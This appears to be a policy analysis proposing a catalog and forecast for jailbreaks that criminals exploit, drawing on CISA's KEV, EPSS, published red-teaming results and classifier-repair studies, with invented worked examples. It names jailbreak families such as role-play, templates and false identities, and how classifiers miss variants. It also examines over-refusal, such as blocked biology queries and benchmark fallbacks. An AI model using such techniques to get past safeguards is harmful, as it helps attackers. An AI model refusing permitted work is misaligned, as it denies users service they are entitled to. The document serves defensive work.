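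The AI Incident Database has the opposite gap. It collects cases of harm, mostly from news stories and research papers. *Position* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections of AI incidents. An updated count from June 2025 lists more than 1,000 entries for this database, most of them not about security. The paper also examines a draft reporting format based on work by the OECD. The format's 29 fields cover matters such as who suffered harm, but none focuses on the attacker or the weaknesses the attacker could exploit.

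To learn that criminals are exploiting a certain jailbreak, someone would have to connect an AVID-style record of the technique with an incident-style record of the harm. Bieringer and colleagues argue that AI security reporting should aim to show which weaknesses attackers exploit, since developers already know that virtually all models have weaknesses.

### Who could confirm misuse and pass it on

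Only the company that runs the model, or investigators who recover a jailbreak prompt elsewhere, for example in malware, could confirm that a jailbreak has been exploited. A catalog would also need people to review the evidence, as CISA's analysts do for software flaws. Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent third party to oversee AI security reporting. It could inspect conversations at the developer's offices without taking copies, which would protect users' privacy better than sending the records out.

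It could then grade the evidence.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Recovered | Investigators found the prompt in malware or a criminal tool, and testers made it work |
| Reviewed | The developer found successful bypasses with a harmful purpose, and an outside reviewer examined the records |
| Developer-reported | The developer found such bypasses, but nobody outside has examined the records |
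| Suspected | Criminals are selling or discussing the technique, but nobody has confirmed its use |

Suspected techniques would go in a private file rather than on the list, which is how CISA handles reports it doesn't fully trust. Techniques with any other grade would qualify for the list, and a developer receiving an entry from a competitor would know from its grade how thoroughly it had been checked.

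Some channels for sharing this information exist. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information, including about jailbreaks. MITRE runs an AI incident sharing scheme under ATLAS. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for a trusted group whose members receive anonymized data about incidents in AI systems in use. The scheme is a precedent for a restricted list, although it covers all kinds of AI incidents.

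A US executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic promised later that month to take part. The clearinghouse may not have started work, and its name suggests it will deal mainly with software flaws. Anthropic also said it would notify the government quickly when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, let the government test the new safeguards Anthropic builds in response, and share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them. It didn't define "significant" or set a time limit.

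So far, companies have signed an agreement to share evidence, MITRE has a working scheme for incidents in general, and Anthropic has made a promise to the government. As their organizers describe them, none of these arrangements includes a running list of exploited jailbreaks. The Forum could probably start one soonest, because its members already hold most of the evidence and have agreed to exchange it. But the companies would be reporting on themselves, so outside reviewers would matter more there than in the other arrangements.

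### Public or restricted?

CISA publishes its catalog so that thousands of organizations know what to patch. A public catalog of exploited jailbreaks would instead inform attackers, who would learn from each entry that a technique works on a certain model and that other criminals find it worth using. People already using the technique would know to switch to another.

The benefit of a public warning to everyone else depends on whether they can act on it. Under the CVE rules, issuers should disclose a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if people other than the supplier need to act. With a hosted model, usually only the developer can repair the safeguards, so most readers can't act on a warning. With an open-weight model, the people running copies need to know, but the warning also helps attackers who have old copies.

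The main argument for publishing is that it holds developers accountable. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explains in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* how it handles the flaws it finds. It treats most problems with a model's behavior case by case, but it can classify universal jailbreaks, and safeguard weaknesses related to cyberattacks or biological weapons, as security vulnerabilities. These must be reproducible, give malicious people meaningful help, and have a specific and feasible fix. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, waiting longer only if the developer is making a real effort. This is partly to keep pressure on developers to fix flaws. For behavioral problems, Transluce also considers whether publicity would help consumers choose safer products.

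Transluce holds back details that would mostly help malicious people, especially if nobody can patch the model. It may also hold back some attack prompts to check later whether a fix works on wording the developer hasn't seen. A catalog could do the same, because a developer that has trained its classifier on every known prompt will easily pass a test made of those prompts.

A public report can describe which kinds of jailbreaks are most effective without including the prompts. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models and found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, with attacks based on role-play and fixed templates among the most effective. They published these results by category and reserved the prompts, templates and code for authorized auditors and trusted researchers.

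Restricted lists of jailbreaks already exist as commercial products. In August 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* showed 92 reports and kept another 767 hidden. Paying customers get access hundreds of days early. The public reports give a severity, the type of flaw, the affected models and a score, but they have no field for malicious use. A small developer with a weakly defended model may also be unable to afford early warning of jailbreaks that affect it.

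Bieringer and colleagues suggest a compromise called a disclosure dataset. Organizations would collect harmful prompts and release them in batches, which spreads out the work of preparing the data and gives developers time to adjust their defenses. Batches would suit routine classifier training but would be too slow for a technique that criminals are already using, since another developer might wait months to hear about it.

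A restricted catalog with a public summary seems the best of these options. Affected developers would get the prompts immediately, vetted researchers would get the descriptions, and the public would get a short entry without enough detail to rebuild the technique. The catalog's managers could publish how many exploited jailbreaks each company had and how long it took to fix them. That would preserve much of the pressure on companies that Transluce wants, unless they responded by looking less hard for misuse.

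### A sample entry

The entry below is fictional, as are both models.

| Field | What member developers see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | EJ-2027-014 | EJ-2027-014 |
| Technique family | False professional identity, built up over several messages | False identity |
| Affected models | Model X 3.1: misuse confirmed. Model Y 2: works in tests, no misuse found | Two models from two companies |
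| Evidence grade | Reviewed. Fourteen accounts with a harmful purpose got answers that the safeguards should have blocked | Reviewed |
| First seen | January 12, 2027, the oldest day in the records when the search began on February 11 | January 2027 or earlier |
| Capability gained | Working exploits for recently patched software, in 15 of 20 test tasks. The best freely available model managed 2 | Moderate help with cyberattacks |
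| Fix status | Model X: a classifier update on February 16 blocks 96% of known variants. Model Y: fix in testing | Fixed on one of two models |

Listing each model separately under "affected models" avoids the confusion in CERT/CC's note, which used a single status for both whether the technique worked and what the company thought of it. It also shows Model Y's developer that a jailbreak criminals have used elsewhere works on Model Y, which is a good reason to finish the fix.

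The "first seen" field includes how far back the search went because the date alone would mislead. The developer of Model X keeps conversations for 30 days, so misuse may have begun long before January 12. A "last seen" date, which CISA's catalog lacks, would be worth adding to show whether attackers stopped using the jailbreak after the classifier update.

The capability field compares the model with other models, much like Anthropic's CJS scale, so it needs a retest whenever a stronger model becomes freely available. If next month's best free model managed 14 of the 20 tasks, the entry would still record real misuse, but the fix would be much less urgent.

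### Designing a forecast

A forecast would try to pick out jailbreaks before criminals misuse them. The main design choices could look like this.

| Part | EPSS | A possible jailbreak forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One CVE | One technique family on one model version |
| Label | Sensors detect an attempt to exploit the flaw | The developer confirms a successful bypass with a harmful purpose |
| Features | Vendor, CVSS metrics, public exploit code, online attention and many others | Maturity stage, success rate on the current model, capability gain, online attention, earlier misuse |
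| Time window | The next 30 days | The next 30 days, with a further 60 days for evidence to arrive |
| Calibration | Forecasts compared with detected attacks | The same, with a correction for misuse that nobody detected |

The unit must include the model version because a technique can work on one version and fail on the next, as 0DIN's tests of Claude models showed. The label requires a harmful purpose because a forecast of all attempts would mostly predict what hobbyists will try next.

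The extra 60 days are needed because developers often discover misuse late. If a developer stopped counting after 30 days, it would mark many techniques as unused when their use just hadn't been discovered yet. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days would have to save those that match a tracked technique, or it would have little left to examine by the end of the period. The features must also come from the day of the forecast. A technique often becomes famous because of an attack, so a model given data from the later publicity would seem to have predicted the attack.

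A developer can check the calibration of its forecasts only against the misuse it detects. If it detects 40% of misused techniques, whatever their type, then when a 10% forecast looks perfectly calibrated, the true probability of misuse is 25% (0.10 ÷ 0.40).

The developer's own repairs would interfere with the test too. If the forecast gives a technique a 60% chance of misuse and the developer blocks it the next day, nobody misuses it and the forecast looks wrong. If the developer left repaired techniques out of the test, it would be testing the forecast only on techniques it had considered less urgent. EPSS has less of this problem because no single organization can patch every copy of a program.

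The largest obstacle is a shortage of data. EPSS learns from attacks on thousands of flaws, but a developer might confirm the misuse of only a few dozen techniques in a year. A complicated model trained on so few cases would mostly learn their accidental details. A simple score based on four or five features would be safer, and experts' probability estimates might work equally well. Companies could also pool their cases if they used the same identifiers.

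Outsiders could start with the more modest task of forecasting whether a public technique will still work on a given model in 30 days. Testers can check the result without private records. The forecast wouldn't predict misuse, but it would show which of the features help predict whether a technique keeps working. It would also help with prioritization, since a technique that is about to stop working anyway doesn't need an early fix.

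### How missed misuse distorts the results

Suppose a developer tracks 1,000 techniques and criminals misuse 50 of them during the forecast period. The developer flags the 100 techniques with the highest forecasts, and criminals misuse 30 of these. The true efficiency is 30% (30 of 100) and the true coverage is 60% (30 of 50).

The developer doesn't know this, because it detects misuse of only 40% of the misused techniques (20 of 50). If detection is equally good for flagged and unflagged techniques, it sees misuse of 12 of the 30 flagged ones and 8 of the 20 unflagged ones, so its measured efficiency is 12%. A manager who saw that 88 of 100 urgent fixes went to techniques with no known misuse might well cancel the program, although criminals were using 18 of those 88.

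Measured coverage is still correct in this case, at 12 of 20, or 60%, because missed detections reduce both numbers in the same proportion. The comparison with random selection is also correct. The flagged group's measured efficiency is 12%, which is six times the 2% rate of detected misuse among all techniques. The true figures, 30% and 5%, give the same ratio.

Neither result holds if detection is better for one group than the other. In each column below, the developer still detects 20 of the 50.

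| | Equal detection | Better for flagged techniques | Worse for flagged techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected among the 30 flagged | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Detected among the 20 not flagged | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Measured efficiency (true value 30%) | 12% | 15% | 9% |
| Measured coverage (true value 60%) | 60% | 75% | 45% |

The middle case is probably the most common. A forecast trained on detected misuse learns to recognize the kind of technique that monitoring catches, and investigators look hardest at the techniques it flags. Both effects make coverage look better than it is. They could also reinforce each other over time, as the developer finds more misuse of the techniques it already suspects, trains the next forecast on those cases, and looks even less at the rest.

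The developer could test for this by picking unflagged techniques at random and investigating them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. The sample would need to be large, because only 20 of the 900 unflagged techniques in the example are misused, and a random sample of 90 would contain about two of those.

A second source of evidence would help more. Suppose outside investigators, working from malware and criminal forums, find 10 misused techniques, including 4 of the 20 the developer detected. The developer has then detected 40% of the techniques the investigators found. If the two methods are independent, it has probably detected about 40% of all misused techniques, which suggests a total of about 50 (20 ÷ 0.40). Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by checking how many animals in a second catch already carry tags from the first.

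Careful criminals are likely to evade both the developer and the investigators, which would make the estimate too low. If 8 of the 10 cases overlapped because both methods found the same careless people, the estimated total would be only 25. The calculation also depends on recognizing when both organizations have found the same technique. If the developer called a technique "false identity" and the investigators called it "fake tester", a shared case would be counted as two, the overlap would shrink, and the estimate would be too high.

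## Where does the comparison with software patching fail?

CISA lists a software flaw in the KEV catalog only if the affected organizations can act on it, usually by installing the vendor's update. A hospital that uses a hosted AI model can't fix the model's safeguards itself, so it has to wait for the developer to do it or stop using the model. A public list with deadlines would therefore help much less with hosted models than with software, and would do almost nothing to stop criminals who run downloaded models.

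### Who has to act

A software vendor fixes faulty code once, but every organization that runs the product must then install the fix, and much of the delay comes at that stage. CISA's deadlines help because they get thousands of organizations to install available fixes sooner, but they don't make vendors write fixes any faster.

The developer of a hosted model can change the safeguards for every user at once, so nobody is left running the old version. Instead, the attention of the engineers and testers who build safeguards and users' tolerance of false refusals (blocked innocent requests) limit how many jailbreaks the developer can fix.

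Each classifier fix can leave less room for the next one, because fixes can increase the share of innocent requests that are refused. Software patches can also disrupt the systems they protect, but installing one rarely makes the next one harder to install. Suppose a developer lets its classifiers refuse at most 0.10% of innocent requests. They already refuse 0.05%, and each new fix adds 0.01 percentage points, so the developer has room for five fixes. If it uses all five on jailbreaks that do little harm, it will have to loosen an existing restriction or improve its classifiers before it can fix a dangerous one.

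CISA's catalog excludes software flaws that have no fix, but the lack of a fix can raise a jailbreak's level on Anthropic's draft severity scale. Both choices make sense, because people use the catalog to decide what to do and the severity level to judge how worried to be. But a jailbreak catalog that copied CISA's third condition, which requires a fix, would leave out some of the most dangerous cases.

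### How developers repair a jailbreak

Developers have several kinds of repair, and only some of them stop the jailbreak from working.

| Repair | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a classifier | Adds examples of the jailbreak to the training data | May refuse more innocent requests |
| Redesign the classifiers | Changes what they examine or how they work together | Can take weeks or months |
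| Retrain the model | Teaches the model itself to refuse | Expensive to repeat for each new jailbreak |
| Ban accounts | Shuts out people it has caught misusing the model | The jailbreak still works for everyone else |
| Limit access | Blocks a whole subject, or reserves it for vetted users | Shuts out many legitimate users |

After Amazon's report, Anthropic used retraining to build a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more innocent coding requests than before, but Anthropic didn't publish how many more. The company said that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extremely strong.

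Requests blocked by the new classifier go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that had matched the reported results in Anthropic's own tests. So the fix probably took very little away from attackers, and some programmers with innocent requests now get answers from a weaker model. The fix may still have been worthwhile to get the export controls lifted. But the 99% figure measures only how well the classifier recognizes one technique, and a classifier can do that perfectly without preventing any harm.

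Fable 5's wide safety margin already disadvantaged users before this change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news article from June 2026, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or fell back to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. People choosing a model therefore had less independent information about Fable 5.

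Redesigning classifiers takes longer but can reduce false refusals and stop more attacks at the same time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers had found attacks that got past a pair of classifiers, one that read the user's request and one that read only the model's answer. The researchers tried a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 messages, about half the rate for the older design (13 in 695,000). The new classifier needed about 50% more computing power, so the researchers then built versions that needed less.

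The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results come from Anthropic, which built the system, and experts outside the bounty program had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Still, the large drop in refusals gives Anthropic room for quick fixes that it would not otherwise have had.

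### Why variants survive

When a vendor properly fixes a flaw in code, every exploit for that flaw stops working, however it is written. A classifier learns from examples to separate harmful text from harmless text, so it has no single mistake to correct, and it may still classify a reworded jailbreak as harmless. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used safety classifier, blocked 72% of plainly harmful prompts when tested without any updates, but did much worse on jailbreak prompts of kinds it had not seen in training.

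Developers therefore train on many imitations of a jailbreak as well as the original. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this defense against six jailbreak methods in *Rapid Response*. They gave the defender one successful example of each method, had a language model write 1,000 imitations per method, and retrained a classifier on the imitations along with harmless requests. This cut the success rate of attacks that used the same methods by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks that used unseen variants by a factor of more than 15.

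The gap between those two results matters to a persistent attacker. If a method originally worked 60% of the time, a 240-fold reduction would leave a success rate of 0.25%, and a 15-fold reduction would leave 4%. In 20 independent attempts, the attacker would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once with the original method and a 56% chance with the variant. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak after it happens, which is often the hardest part.

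In 2025, Anthropic tried the same approach on about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written. It trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half, and the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. But the testers had written all the prompts before this classifier existed, so they had no chance to adapt to it. The classifier also wrongly flagged 21.5% of the questions in a set of difficult biology problems, up from 17.9%.

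Some models may learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. This could explain why three of the eight open-weight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests asked plainly. A model like that would do well in a jailbreak test but would also refuse a novelist who wanted help with a villain's dialogue.

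A result from commercial use suggests that developers can avoid this. Sangfor, a security company, sells a guardrail, a safety classifier that businesses put in front of their chatbots. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor updates it. After staff confirm that a new kind of attack or harmful request is getting through, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system concentrates on examples that the current guardrail gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, then retrains the guardrail. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

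One of these updates targeted role-play attacks. The original guardrail caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts in the test but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The updated version caught 98% of the harmful prompts and blocked 2% of the harmless ones. Its training data included harmless requests written in the same style as the attacks, which trained the guardrail not to block prompts for their style alone. A repair can therefore reduce false refusals, at least when the existing safeguard is crude.

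Between April and June 2026, this system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a less common language, in which the models that write the training examples are weak. The people who built the system ran the tests. It handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks that develop over a long conversation. It carried over fairly well to attacks from published research, on which the final guardrail had F1 scores of 92 to 97 out of 100, compared with 96 to 98 on attacks of the same three types from Sangfor's own traffic.

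Ranking jailbreaks matters less when they can be fixed quickly. Sangfor's staff used to handle three or four new threats a month and had to choose among them. A developer that can fix a jailbreak in a day can work through all the ones it confirms. Evidence of real-world use matters most for the jailbreaks that remain, whose fixes require a new classifier design or would cause many false refusals.

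### What Vassilev's proof shows

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), NIST's Apostol Vassilev argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If he is right, developers can never finish fixing jailbreaks. His argument adapts a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

Vassilev's 2025 preprint gives the full argument. It models the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The statement here is that no program of n bits or fewer outputs a particular forbidden prompt. This must be true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs that short.

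Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that goes through every prompt and every possible proof until it finds such a prompt, and outputs it. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to store. That is only about 20 bits when n is a million, so for a large enough n the whole program is much shorter than n bits. This short program would output a prompt that no short program can produce, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, even when it is true.

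The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A classifier can block a prompt without knowing anything about the shortest program that outputs it. A guardrail that refused every request would stop every jailbreak, even though the theorem would still apply to it. Showing that some jailbreak will always get through requires another premise, such as that a useful model must answer many requests whose purpose is ambiguous.

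Vassilev gives good reasons to accept that premise. The same sentence can be a history question, an academic question or a request for attack instructions, and people can disguise a request in endless ways. Test results also support the premise, since the UK AI Security Institute's testers eventually broke every system they tried. But these are observations about language and current models, and the theorem doesn't make them any more certain.

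Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't show how many jailbreaks a model has, how long they take to find or how much harm they do, and it gives attackers no method for finding one. Vassilev expects updates to help, because a prompt that beats the old guardrails may fail against the new ones, and recommends constantly searching for weaknesses, updating continuously and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. According to NIST, the aim is to make finding a new jailbreak take more resources than attackers have. A developer with that aim should prefer a repair that increases the resources needed for a whole family of attacks over one that blocks a popular wording.

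### Models that people have downloaded

A developer can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's classifiers. A thief who stole a closed model's weights could do the same. In 2025, Anthropic considered the possibility that a thief would use a stolen model privately or make it widely available without safeguards, and judged both unlikely because of its security measures.

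Downloaded models look more like ordinary software, since many people run their own copies and each copy needs updating. But a company has good reason to patch vulnerable software because it is the likely victim of an attack, while a criminal who runs a downloaded model is the attacker and has no reason to install a better safeguard. A list with deadlines could help a bank that uses an open-weight model in its customer chatbot, because the bank could install an updated guardrail like Sangfor's, but it wouldn't change the criminal's copy.

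Evidence of use therefore comes too late to protect these copies. For severe harms, the developer has to decide before release, based on what the model could do once someone removes its safeguards.

### Frequent small harms and one possible catastrophe

For hosted models, a developer could fix the jailbreaks criminals are using and leave the others until somebody uses them. The comparison of expected losses below, in which all the numbers are invented, shows where this rule goes wrong.

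| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Small frauds | An attack that kills thousands of people |
| Observed malicious use | 2,000 frauds a month | None |
| Expected harmful uses per month if not fixed | 2,000 | 0.0001 (a 1 in 10,000 chance of one attack) |
| Loss per harmful use | $500 | $100 billion |
| Expected loss per month | $1 million | $10 million |

The $100 billion could represent 10,000 deaths, valued at $10 million each. Both columns include only harmful uses that would not happen without the jailbreak. B comes first by a factor of ten, although criminals use A every day and nobody has ever used B.

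The result depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of an attack were one in a million, B's expected loss would be $100,000 and A would come first. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not make confident quantitative statements about expected damage from catastrophic misuse. A developer can still calculate the break-even probability, which here is 1 in 100,000 ($1 million ÷ $100 billion), and ask whether it can be confident that the true chance is lower. It probably can't be confident if experts have confirmed that the jailbroken model gives real help with such an attack, but perhaps it can if they found the answers vague or wrong.

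This check also helps against exaggeration, because without it anyone could push a jailbreak up the list by mentioning biological weapons. Many jailbreaks make a model's answers less detailed, so a developer should ask for evidence that the jailbroken model still gives dangerous help before treating a claim the way it would treat B.

Seeing no misuse of B is weak evidence that B is safe. If monitoring would detect half of all misuse, finding none would roughly halve the chance that someone is already misusing B. Even if it also halved the chance of a future attack, B's expected loss would still be $5 million a month, five times A's. Monitoring would have to catch more than 90% of misuse before finding none could justify fixing A first. The people most likely to attempt a mass-casualty attack may also be the most careful to avoid detection, and someone could start using B tomorrow.

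The harm from waiting also differs greatly between A and B. A developer that waits until it has seen 20 frauds through A has allowed about $10,000 of losses, and what it learns can prevent thousands more frauds. An early victim's report of a software exploit similarly protects later targets, but the first confirmed use of B could be the catastrophe that a fix was meant to prevent.

Waiting for evidence of exploitation is easier to defend if an attacker needs weeks or months of help, as Anthropic assumed in 2025, because a developer that noticed the jailbreak quickly could interrupt the project. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. But a developer can't interrupt an attacker whose jailbreak it hasn't noticed. Anthropic also acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that need only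 a little guidance.

### When observed use should set the order

Let u be the expected number of harmful uses of a jailbreak before it is fixed, and L the loss from each. Ranking by expected loss means ranking by u × L, so A comes before B when:

uᴬ ÷ uᴮ > Lᴮ ÷ Lᴬ

Evidence of use mainly improves the estimate of u. In the example, A has 20 million times as many expected harmful uses as B, but each use of B would do 200 million times as much damage, so B ranks first because of its potential harm.

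Most choices are less extreme. Suppose jailbreak C would cause a loss of $2,000 per fraud, but nobody seems to be using it, so the developer expects ten uses a month and a monthly loss of $20,000. A causes a quarter as much damage per use but is used 200 times as often, so its expected monthly loss is $1 million and the developer should fix it first. When jailbreaks cause roughly similar harm per use, developers should usually rank them by observed use, because use varies far more than harm.

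The time each repair takes can change which one should come first. Suppose one team can fix A in a day but needs ten days for B. Starting with A leaves B open for an extra day, which costs about $333,000 ($10 million ÷ 30). Starting with B leaves A open for an extra ten days, which costs about the same. If B needed more than ten days, the team should fix A first, even though B has the higher expected loss. The developer could avoid this choice by temporarily blocking the whole subject that B concerns while it works on a precise fix.

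Evidence that criminals use a jailbreak doesn't by itself justify every possible fix, because the benefit of a fix must also exceed its cost. If half the criminals using jailbreak A would switch to a variant, fixing A saves $500,000 a month instead of $1 million. If the fix also caused a million false refusals a month, each costing a user one dollar in lost time, it would cost twice what it saves, and the developer should look for a better fix.

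Anthropic has already put potential harm first in biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Its assessments had shown that the model could give a malicious person abilities not available elsewhere, but it cited no case in which anyone had used Fable 5 that way. For two months, ordinary health questions went to a weaker model. Anthropic then introduced a more precise classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while the company improved the classifier.

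### What carries over from software

Defenders of the comparison can reply that software teams don't wait for attacks either. When CISA introduced the KEV catalog, it kept in force an earlier directive on high and critical flaws in internet-facing systems. According to CISA's (2026) summary, the 2026 directive also considers exposure, automation and technical impact, none of which requires an attack to have happened.

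This is a good reply, and developers could similarly ask whether the model is open to the public, whether the jailbreak works without skill or repeated attempts, and how much dangerous help it gives. But the directive divides technical impact into only two levels. Jailbreaks can lead to anything from an embarrassing joke to mass deaths, so potential harm needs a finer scale and more influence on which jailbreaks are fixed first.

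Under the KEV catalog, a software flaw becomes more urgent to fix once someone exploits it. Similarly, evidence that criminals are using a jailbreak is a reason to raise its priority. But a lack of such evidence should never be a reason to lower the priority of a jailbreak that could contribute to severe harm.

| Potential harm | No malicious use observed | Malicious use observed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Start repairs as soon as testers confirm the dangerous help | Also block the subject temporarily, ban the accounts and search past conversations for other users |
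| Limited | Repair when the fix is cheap and causes few false refusals | Move it ahead of other jailbreaks with similar harms |
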